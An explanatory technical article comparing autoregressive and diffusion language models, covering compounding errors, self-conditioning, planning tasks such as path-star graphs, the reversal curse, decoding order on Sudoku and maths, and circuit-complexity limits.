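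For models that can decode in any order, the second approach computes the probability exactly in one pass. Other diffusion models can use an approximate version that becomes more accurate with more compute. The exact calculation that Wang and colleagues used for scoring would take a lot of compute here, since it requires a separate pass for each token, or 1,000 passes for a 1,000-token answer.

Despite these difficulties, DiffusionGemma's training already includes reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues list four existing methods that they could apply to iLLaDA. Diffusion may even have an advantage, because a model that generates text faster could try more practice answers in the same time, which might make up for less accurate probabilities.

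## Do errors pile up when text is generated one token at a time?

An autoregressive model never changes a token after writing it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that mistakes therefore build up until long answers are almost certain to be wrong. His slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, show a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If every new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, then

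P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004 per cent of the time. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

### What the formula assumes

The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent of each other, and the model can never recover from an error. LeCun's slides for a September 2025 seminar include the second premise in the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

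Independence turns out to matter least. Let eₜ be the probability that token t leaves the tree of correct answers, given that the text was still inside it. By the chain rule, the probability of a correct answer is exactly

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

even if errors depend on each other. This product falls exponentially only if the average error rate stays above some fixed level as texts get longer.

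*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the constant error rate. It argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, and replaces the formula with (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the error rate of the other tokens. But concentrating the errors doesn't by itself make a long text more likely to be flawless. At a uniform rate of 0.01, a 1,000-token text has ten errors on average. If all ten fall on 90 key tokens, each of those has an error rate of 0.11, and the chance of a flawless text is 0.0025 per cent, lower than at the uniform rate. The objection works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for a program full of boilerplate, but less so for a long calculation in which every line matters.

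### What changes if the model can recover

An answer that leaves LeCun's tree can't return, by definition, because the tree contains every possible beginning of a correct answer. But a worked solution can include a mistake, correct it, and still count as correct. In that case the mistake is inside the tree, and e is much smaller than the rate at which the model writes something false.

Miranda suggests modelling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a model that is off track gets back with probability 0.1. In the long run, it is on track 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 91 per cent, of the time. Starting on track, the probability of being there after n steps is

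10/11 + (1/11) × 0.89ⁿ

| Steps | On track, no repair | On track, repair rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90.9% |

The last column gives the chance that the model is on track at the end. The chance of getting through 1,000 steps without any mistake is still 0.004 per cent, and this is the figure that matters for some outputs, such as a long password. The repair rate also has to be high compared with the error rate. If the repair rate were 0.001, the model would be on track only about 9 per cent of the time.

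Models sometimes repair their mistakes. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. Gemma 4 did this in the arithmetic example when it corrected its first answer from −1 to −25. Such examples show that recovery is possible, but whether errors pile up over a long text depends on how often models recover.

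An outside checker can raise the repair rate. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model gets one more independent try, the error rate per step drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Real checkers and retries are less reliable. Miranda proposes using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test whether the two-state chain or LeCun's formula better fits the success rates of real systems at different lengths, but reports no data yet.

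### Exposure bias

LeCun's argument is different from exposure bias, a training problem it is easily confused with. Under teacher forcing, a model learns to continue correct text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own output. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, as a result, every prediction after an error depends on corrupted text, and the model's probabilities move away from those for the true text.

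The mathematics comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. A car trained only on good driving has no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, so a small mistake can put it in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if a learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, its total number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². This is because the chance of making the first mistake at any given step is at most ε, and that mistake can lead to mistakes at all the remaining steps.

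For example, if ε = 0.001 and every mistake stays isolated, the learner makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If everything after the first mistake is also wrong, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the average number of mistakes.

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts for itself, and the expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches. When mistakes are easy enough to undo, the total then grows only in proportion to T. Reinforcement learning can do something similar for language models, because it trains them on text they have written themselves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) traces this use of reinforcement learning to a 2015 proposal by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues.

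Exposure bias matters only after the first mistake, when it makes recovery less likely and further mistakes more likely. It therefore cannot lower the chance of a text with no mistakes. It also doesn't follow from the chain rule. An autoregressive model can train on its own output, and a diffusion model that trains only on artificially damaged text has a similar mismatch between training and generation.

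### Testing the premises

Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

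All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. With a constant error rate of 1 per cent, a model's chance of a flawless run would stay above half for 68 turns. For that chance to fall below half within 15 turns, the error rate has to average at least 4.5 per cent per turn, so the rate must have risen after the first turn, even in runs with no earlier mistakes. The assumption of a constant error rate is therefore false, and long tasks are harder than it implies.

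To test whether errors are independent, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which they attribute to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history.

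They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely continuations will predict more errors after a history full of errors. Larger models performed better in long contexts. Given a clean history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, had almost perfect accuracy at turn 100, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The researchers also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic tests, including an online shopping task.

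*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives a simple formula for this kind of feedback. The 2026 paper assumes that each earlier step's failure probability, multiplied by a constant c, adds to the failure probability of the current step. If every step would fail with probability q after a perfect start, step t then fails with probability

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q and c both equal to 0.01, the failure rate grows from 1 per cent at the first step to 2.7 per cent at the hundredth. The formula is meant to give an intuition and has not been fitted to data. It also assumes that the effect of an error never fades, so it rules out recovery.

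Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. Alternatively, the program's deletion of reasoning from earlier turns may have helped by making the models reason from scratch each turn. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

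This result supports the view that errors in reasoning models are close to independent of each other. The test measures whether a model avoids new mistakes after old ones, so it provides little evidence about whether the model goes back and fixes the old ones.

### How long can a task be?

Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's premises to make a more optimistic point. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has

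ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For s = 0.5, raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the length from 69 steps to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which might look like stagnation on a test with short questions, makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

They then measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six. With it, the September 2025 results were:

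| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01 per cent per addition under LeCun's formula. This rate excludes any errors the model corrected along the way, because the test scores only the final sum. A model can also add numbers in groups, so 2,176 additions don't have to form a single chain.

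Evidence from realistic work comes mainly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps, which is roughly what one would expect from LeCun's argument. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

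These horizons refute the prediction that autoregressive models must fail at long tasks, but not the exponential formula, which fits any horizon if e is small enough. If a successful run took 100,000 tokens, e would have to be about 0.0007 per cent for half of all runs to succeed. Agents on software tasks can run their code and fix what fails, so a low e may result as much from fixing mistakes as from making few of them.

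Requiring higher reliability shortens the tasks a model can handle. If the risk of failure were constant over time, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would reach 80 per cent on tasks of up to 8.7 hours and 99 per cent only on tasks of up to 23 minutes. METR has not measured the 99 per cent horizon because this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR expects the 99 per cent trend to be similar to those at 50 and 80 per cent, which closely resemble each other. Small risks that compound are still a practical problem for someone who needs an agent to work unsupervised.

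### Does diffusion escape the problem?

The product of (1 − eₜ) terms applies to diffusion models too, because their finished texts also follow some probability distribution, and the chain rule can break any distribution into left-to-right factors. Diffusion can change the error rates, for example by repairing mistakes before the text is final.

Plain masked diffusion lacks this advantage because it never changes a token after choosing it. DiffusionGemma can change any token in its current canvas, but Google DeepMind notes that earlier canvases are "permanently frozen". An average answer of about 4,000 tokens fills 16 canvases. If each canvas had a 5 per cent chance of being frozen with a serious mistake in it, and later text never corrected these mistakes, only 44 per cent of answers would be free of them. The model can still write a correction in a later canvas, just as an autoregressive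 model can in later text.

Revision also helps only if the network can detect errors. Before fine-tuning, DiffusionGemma solved none of a set of Sudoku puzzles, despite using an average of about 41 denoising steps. After Google DeepMind fine-tuned a small set of added weights on such puzzles, the model solved 84.4 per cent with about 11 steps. The sampler allowed revision both before and after fine-tuning, so the improvement came from training.

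If a model takes too few steps, errors can spread through the canvas even while it can still be revised. After the first stage of its training, for example, DiffusionGemma produced repetition loops when run for 48 steps. These loops resemble self-conditioning, since each repetition probably makes the next one look more likely. They also trigger adaptive stopping, which ends the process before the model can revise the text further.

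At that stage, the model's results kept improving up to 192 steps per canvas, little more than one token per step, which Google DeepMind describes as roughly autoregressive generation in any order. The developers attribute the finished model's occasional stuttering to its small number of steps. On most benchmarks, the same weights score higher when used to generate one token at a time, so the ability to revise does not yet make up for the quality lost by decoding in parallel.

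### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has not changed his conclusion. In a talk at Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models instead. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he still considers large language models a dead end.

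LeCun's reasons now go well beyond compounding errors. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he was surprised by how well such simple prediction works for text, and explains that a model can give a probability to every possible next word because there are only finitely many. He then names three limitations, none based on the (1 − e)ⁿ formula. Models that predict every detail don't suit noisy data from the physical world. A "pure LLM" doesn't search for an answer or plan by predicting the results of its actions. And training on expert answers can never cover the endless variety of questions people ask.

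LeCun also acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, but he no longer counts these as pure language models. By that standard, some of the progress on long tasks may come from the kind of redesign he called for. If so, the redesign has mostly added search, checking and reinforcement learning to models that still write one token at a time. Errors can also build up in his own proposed design, in which a world model plans several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state into the next prediction.

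## Does next-token prediction prevent planning ahead?

An autoregressive model writes the first word of an answer before the last, but this doesn't in principle prevent it from planning ahead. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. If a network computed these exactly, the probability it gave each first word would take into account every answer that could follow. Training may still fail to produce such a network, and the best-known evidence that it can fail comes from a very simple puzzle.

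### The path-star task

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) tested models on star-shaped graphs, in which several separate paths lead outward from a central start point. The prompt lists all the links in shuffled order and names the start and a goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write out the path from the start to the goal.

Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 4, and the links are 7→3, 3→9, 9→4, 7→5, 5→1 and 1→8. The answer is 7, 3, 9, 4. The only choice is whether to write 3 or 5 after the 7, and the easy way to decide is to trace the path back from the goal, from 4 to 9 to 3 to 7.

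Teacher forcing gives the network a shortcut. When it learns to predict the 9, its input already contains the correct 3, so it only has to find the link that begins with 3. It can learn to predict the 4 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to trace paths backward. Only the first decision still requires that skill. Tracing the path back takes several look-ups in a row, and one wrong look-up makes the result no better than a guess, so getting only some of them right earns no partial credit. If the network had ten candidate operations for each of five look-ups, it would have to find the one correct combination among 100,000.

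Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs until the models reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers gave them a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

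The task became much easier when models were trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the start. Even models without pretraining learned it, although they still used teacher forcing and predicted one token at a time. The failure therefore depends on which predictions the model has to learn from the training text. It also differs from accumulating errors because it happens at the first step.

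The researchers also tried "teacherless" training, which replaces the answer tokens in the input with a dummy token, so the network must predict the whole path from the prompt. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the network learned the points nearest the goal first. On most graphs, it couldn't even fit the training data. Predicting tokens jointly can remove the shortcut, but the network doesn't reliably learn to find the path.

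### How far does the failure extend?

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens in story-writing, where an author may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book. They didn't test this. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) calls the broader claim unfounded, or at least extremely limited, because small changes make the path-star task learnable.

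Frydenlund reproduced the failure on graphs with as few as nine points. Listing each path's links in order, though still mixed in with the links of other paths, was enough to make the task learnable. With causal attention, the vectors for one link can't use links that appear later in the prompt, so a fully shuffled list forces the network to learn separate methods for links that come before and after. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the attention pattern.

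Other remedies hide or randomly replace some of the earlier answer tokens during training, or train the model at each position to rank the later tokens of the path as well as the next one. Frydenlund argues that these methods help by creating intermediate problems, such as finding a point two links back, that are parts of the full search.

Hiding tokens and ranking future ones change what each position learns, so the success of these methods partly supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's case. Reordering the links doesn't change what each position learns, so its success refutes the claim that plain next-token training can't learn the task at all. But the graphs had only two to five paths, and learning became harder as they grew. An earlier Frydenlund paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), had already shown that a decoder-only transformer can represent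 the solution, suggesting that the difficulty lies in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimisation.

### Tasks with many right answers

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, looked for a milder version of the problem in open-ended tasks. One of their examples is writing a riddle such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before choosing the spies and the shoes.

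In the simplest task, each training example names two siblings and then their parent, and the model has to produce new examples. The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. Under teacher forcing, however, the network can easily infer the parent from the two siblings already in the input, so it has to learn which children go together. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 links between parents and children but 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings. Next-token training can still succeed, but it needs far more data.

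In the other three tasks, the model must produce triangles from a memorised graph, or lists of links that form a circle or a line when rearranged. Reversing the text doesn't help with these because no token is a natural place to start.

Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, new and not duplicates. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model partly to predict the whole answer at once, which raised its score nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. A 90-million-parameter diffusion model beat a GPT-2 model of similar size on all four tasks, by a factor of up to five. The next-token models lost points mostly for repeating their training examples.

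These tasks are tiny, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink with more data. They also tested real text by training larger GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. The multi-token objective made those summaries only slightly more varied, and not on every dataset.

They also found a remedy that keeps next-token training. They put a random string before each training example and a new one before each request. The models then gave varied answers even with greedy decoding. One possible reason is that the string lets the network select one idea before it generates any text, much as the random codes do in a Parallel Language Model. They say they don't understand why arbitrary strings work so well.

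### Looking for plans inside a model

Large models trained on ordinary text sometimes plan ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In one test, the prompt included the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", as quoted by the journalist Mathew Ingram. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, and it built the second line to end in "rabbit".

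Next-token training can produce planning in two ways. First, poets choose their rhymes in advance, so a network that predicts the coming rhyme can predict the words before it more accurately. Second, a transformer's later predictions use the keys and values from earlier positions, so the loss on each token also trains the computation at the positions before it. For example, the loss on "rabbit" adjusts what the network computes at the line break.

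*What's the plan?* (2026) tested many models with a simpler method called steering, which changes a network's internal vectors while it runs. Steering could change the rhyme a model produced or its answer to a question, which is stronger evidence of planning than finding that the network represents the word. The circuits involved resembled those in Haiku. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning that led to it. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the answer appeared in the text.

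Rhymes may be easier to learn than path-star graphs because even a partial solution helps the model. A vague expectation of "rabbit" or "habit" improves its prediction of the words leading up to the rhyme, and ordinary text contains examples of every difficulty. This would fit Frydenlund's account, though nobody has tested it on rhymes. The evidence also covers only short plans, such as the end of the next line, so we can't conclude much from it about whether a model plans a long argument before starting it.

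### The reversal curse

A related weakness is that models can have trouble reversing a fact they learned in one direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in 2023, after finding that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". Later that year, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the example of GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

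The chain rule doesn't cause this either. It describes the probability of the sentence that names Cruise first, and a model can get that probability exactly right without learning anything about a sentence that begins with his mother. The model fails to generalise from one sentence to the other. Lv and colleagues attribute the problem to training objectives, particularly next-token prediction, which doesn't train the model to predict the earlier name from the later one.

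Training a masked diffusion model does include that kind of prediction. Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. The model was given one line and had to produce either the next or the previous one, without special training for the task.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
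| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

LLaDA's accuracy is far more balanced between next and previous lines, but mostly because it is so much worse at the next line. It beats Qwen2.5 on previous lines by about 22 of the 496 pairs. The two autoregressive models had also trained on much more text, so the comparison is better evidence of how the training objective affects balance than of how it affects knowledge. The task also suits LLaDA particularly well, because its training includes recovering a missing line that comes before a visible one. By contrast, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" would be a new sentence for a masked model as well.

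Autoregressive models can get similar practice from reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text in both directions, while keeping chosen strings such as names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same compute, and better on standard tasks than those trained on the same data. The curse therefore depends on the order of the training text, and fixing it doesn't require a different kind of model.

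### Sudoku and the order of solving

In a Sudoku, the easiest cell to fill may be anywhere, and filling it often makes another cell easy. Kim and colleagues used such puzzles to test how much the order of solving matters. They trained masked diffusion models with 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million parameters for Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. They also trained autoregressive models with 42 million parameters, some on solutions that included a suitable solving order for each puzzle and others on solutions without one.

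| Model and order | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order given | 9.73% | not reported | 80.31% |
| Autoregressive, solving order taught | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |
| Masked, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Masked, highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Masked, largest margin first | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |

The three masked rows come from the same trained network for each puzzle type, so changing the decoding order alone raises Sudoku accuracy from 6.88 to 89.49 per cent. The margin is the difference between the probabilities of a cell's two most likely digits. Suppose one cell has probabilities of 0.48 for a 3 and 0.47 for a 7, while another has 0.45 for a 5 and about 0.07 for each other digit. The probability rule fills the first cell, while the margin rule fills the second. If the probabilities were accurate, the first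 cell would be the slightly safer guess, so the large gain suggests that the network's probabilities are unreliable when two digits have similar probabilities.

Order matters just as much for the autoregressive models. Teaching them a solving order raised their Sudoku score from 9.73 to 87.18 per cent, nearly closing the gap with diffusion. But the masked diffusion model found a good order without being taught one, and with a much smaller network. It also did better on the harder puzzles, which need techniques that the training puzzles did not.

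Diffusion models can do better with a learned order for filling cells than with a fixed rule. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) trained a small extra network on 1,000 puzzles to choose which cell a 1-billion-parameter masked model should fill next. The learned order did much better than the probability and margin rules, and also beat an order based on human solving techniques.

DiffusionGemma's jump from 0 to 84.4 per cent on Sudoku after fine-tuning is weaker evidence about planning. It shows that the model can learn Sudoku, but not that diffusion helped, because Google DeepMind didn't fine-tune the original Gemma 4 on the same puzzles for comparison. Google chose Sudoku because, according to its developer guide, left-to-right models can't "evaluate future placeholders or backtrack". Kim and colleagues' autoregressive model scored 87.18 per cent without doing either, though on puzzles that don't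 require backtracking. A fair test would fine-tune Gemma 4 twice, once on solutions written in reading order and once on solutions written in an order in which a solver could work them out.

### Writing the reasoning first

The arithmetic example in which Gemma 4 began with −1 and DiffusionGemma settled on −25 also depends on the order of writing. The prompt asked for the answer first and Google DeepMind had turned off both models' reasoning modes, so Gemma 4 had to commit to the start of its answer after one forward pass, while DiffusionGemma could revise its answer over several.

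Gemma 4's written calculation was correct, so if the prompt had asked for the reasoning first, the model could have copied the result into its answer. The example shows an advantage of diffusion when a format puts the conclusion first, as a form or a data file might. It doesn't show that an autoregressive model can't solve the problem.

A model that writes out its reasoning can make decisions in a different order from the one in which they appear in its final answer. In the path-star task, it could first write the path backward from the goal, which models learn easily, and then copy it in forward order. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result doesn't conflict with proofs that written steps make hard problems learnable, because their task doesn't let the model write any steps before the first decision. Written steps also raise the formal limits on what a transformer can compute.

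Letting a model write out intermediate steps is not always enough. Frydenlund cites experiments by Saparov and colleagues in which transformers struggled with larger graphs even when they could write out a systematic search. For open-ended tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that listing candidate ideas in text is an efficient way to find varied ones, since there may be too many to list.

### Does a free order help with reasoning?

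On puzzles, a diffusion model that can generate tokens in any order can start with the easy parts. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this freedom is a drawback in maths and programming because it lets the model put off the decisions that matter most. They had diffusion models solve each problem many times and measured Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k matters for reinforcement learning because it can reward only correct answers that the model finds. The table gives results for LLaDA.

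| Decoding order | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 78.0% | 99.0% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
| By confidence | 78.6% | 97.0% | 40.5% | 67.1% |
| Random | 43.3% | 97.5% | 12.4% | 64.9% |

Confidence-based decoding is at least as good as left-to-right decoding for a single attempt, but it gains less from further attempts. With 1,024 attempts at each HumanEval problem, 21.3 per cent of problems were solved only by left-to-right decoding and 0.6 per cent only by confidence-based decoding. In tests by Li and colleagues, however, left-to-right order was far ahead for LLaDA even on a single answer, at 71.9 per cent against 51.9, though not for Dream.

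Ni and colleagues attribute this to words such as "Therefore" and "Since", which often determine where an argument goes next. When the model generates text from left to right, it has to choose such a word while several continuations are still open. When it fills in the words it is most confident about first, it tends to skip that word, fill in easier text after it and come back when only one choice still fits. The researchers confirmed that the model was much less uncertain about these words by the time it filled them in.

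They then trained LLaDA by reinforcement learning, having it generate its attempts strictly from left to right, which also let them compute the probability of an answer exactly. GSM8K accuracy rose from 78.6 to 89.1 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent when they used a fixed random order. The trained model could still decode several tokens at once, and its lead over the original LLaDA on MBPP grew from 10.6 points at one token per step to 25.5 at about five.

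In *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) accept that coverage falls but attribute this to a detail of the decoder. LLaDA's usual rule draws a random token for every blank and keeps the one with the highest probability, so an unusual token survives only if no other blank draws a more probable one. Suppose there are 128 blanks, each with one token at a probability of 0.1 and 19 others sharing the remaining 0.9. A single blank draws one of the less probable tokens 90 per cent of the time, but the rule keeps one on the first step only if all 128 blanks do so, which happens about once in 720,000 attempts.

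The alternative is to choose the most confident position first and then draw a token only there. LLaDA still puts off uncertain words under this rule, but its Pass@k was about as good as in left-to-right order. At a temperature of 1.2, more than a third of the tokens it chose were not the most probable ones, compared with about 1 per cent under the usual rule. The usual rule's filtering may also explain why Ni and colleagues found that confidence-based decoding needed higher temperatures to perform best.

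This is strong evidence that putting off hard decisions is not the main cause of the lost variety. It doesn't fully settle the question, because Ni and colleagues also tried choosing positions by margin and by entropy, and neither matched left-to-right order. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) lists other proposed explanations, including that easy tokens carry too little information to guide the rest of the solution.

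Jeon and colleagues then beat left-to-right order by also having the model fill its most uncertain position first and the rest in order of confidence. Of the HumanEval problems missed on a first attempt, 64 attempts with this method solved 69.7 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent for left-to-right order. Using such attempts in reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.0 to 3.6 points across three training methods. The best score was 85.3 per cent, below the 89.1 per cent that Ni and colleagues reached with different training settings.

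*Fork-dLLM* (2026) combines the two orders. It fills all positions that pass a confidence threshold in parallel. When none pass, it fills the leftmost blank instead of the easiest one. These leftmost-blank steps produced about an eighth of the tokens but accounted for nearly half of the total entropy. The method matched the Pass@k of left-to-right decoding with a third to a half as many forward passes.

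## What can each kind of model compute in principle?

A language model can fail at a problem because training didn't find the right weights, or because no weights could solve it. Expressivity theorems are about the second case. Researchers fix a design, such as a transformer with a certain number of layers, let the input grow without limit, and prove which problems some choice of weights can solve and in how many steps.

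### Depth and size

Suppose a program has to add 1,024 numbers. If it goes through the list in order, it needs 1,023 additions, and each one after the first uses the result of the one before. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it can do 512 additions at once, then 256, then 128, and so on, reaching the total after 10 rounds. Both methods use 1,023 additions, since 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023, but the second takes about a hundredth of the time.

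Complexity theorists describe such calculations as circuits, which are layers of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is its number of layers, which measures how many steps must happen one after another. The table lists the main classes of problems for inputs of length n. In the first four classes, circuit size may grow only polynomially with n, for example as n² or n³.

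| Class | Allowed depth | Example or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant, with gates that take any number of inputs | Does the text contain a comma? |
| TC0 | Constant, with extra gates that can count | Is the number of 1s even? |
| NC1 | Proportional to log n, with two-input gates | Where do five cups end up after n rearrangements? |
| NC | Any fixed power of log n | Problems that parallel computers solve fast |
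| P | No limit on depth, but polynomial time | Problems that ordinary computers solve efficiently |

Each class contains the ones above it. AC0 is smaller than TC0 because its circuits can't compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd), as mathematicians proved in the 1980s. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1 and that NC is smaller than P, and several theorems about language models assume this.

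A transformer has the same number of layers regardless of prompt length, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. One forward pass is therefore a circuit of constant depth. It can compute only functions in AC0 if the network stores every number with a fixed number of bits, and only functions in TC0 if the precision may grow slowly with input length.

Chain of thought adds depth by connecting many shallow passes into one longer calculation, since each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if it writes polynomially many reasoning steps. It stays within TC0 if it writes only about log n steps, where n is the length of the input.

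These classes describe what happens as inputs get longer, so they don't show that a particular model fails at a particular length. A single pass through a large network might have enough layers for ten rounds of pairwise addition, and adding a million numbers takes only 20 rounds.

### Masked diffusion with a planner

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) splits a masked diffusion model into a planner, which chooses the positions to fill, and a predictor, which chooses the tokens. Both are fixed-precision transformers. The planner may also reopen filled positions, though a model without this ability can do the same with more space.

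This diffusion model is provably equivalent to a padded looped transformer, which runs the same layers over its input repeatedly and has extra blank positions as workspace. Both take the same number of steps, but the diffusion model needs more workspace by a logarithmic factor because it passes only tokens from one step to the next, while the looped transformer passes whole vectors.

The equivalence determines what masked diffusion can compute with a polynomial amount of space. A constant number of denoising steps gives exactly AC0, so a model that always finishes in eight steps, for example, can solve the same class of problems as a single pass with the same workspace. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of log n, the class is exactly NC.

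A diffusion model needs only about log n steps to recognize any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading the text once. In the cup game, for example, two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the model can combine 1,024 of them in pairs and finish in 10 rounds. A model that reasons in writing would normally note the order of the cups after every move, which takes 1,024 steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it can't in general solve the game in about log n steps, because that few steps would keep it within TC0, and the cup game is one of the hardest problems in NC1.

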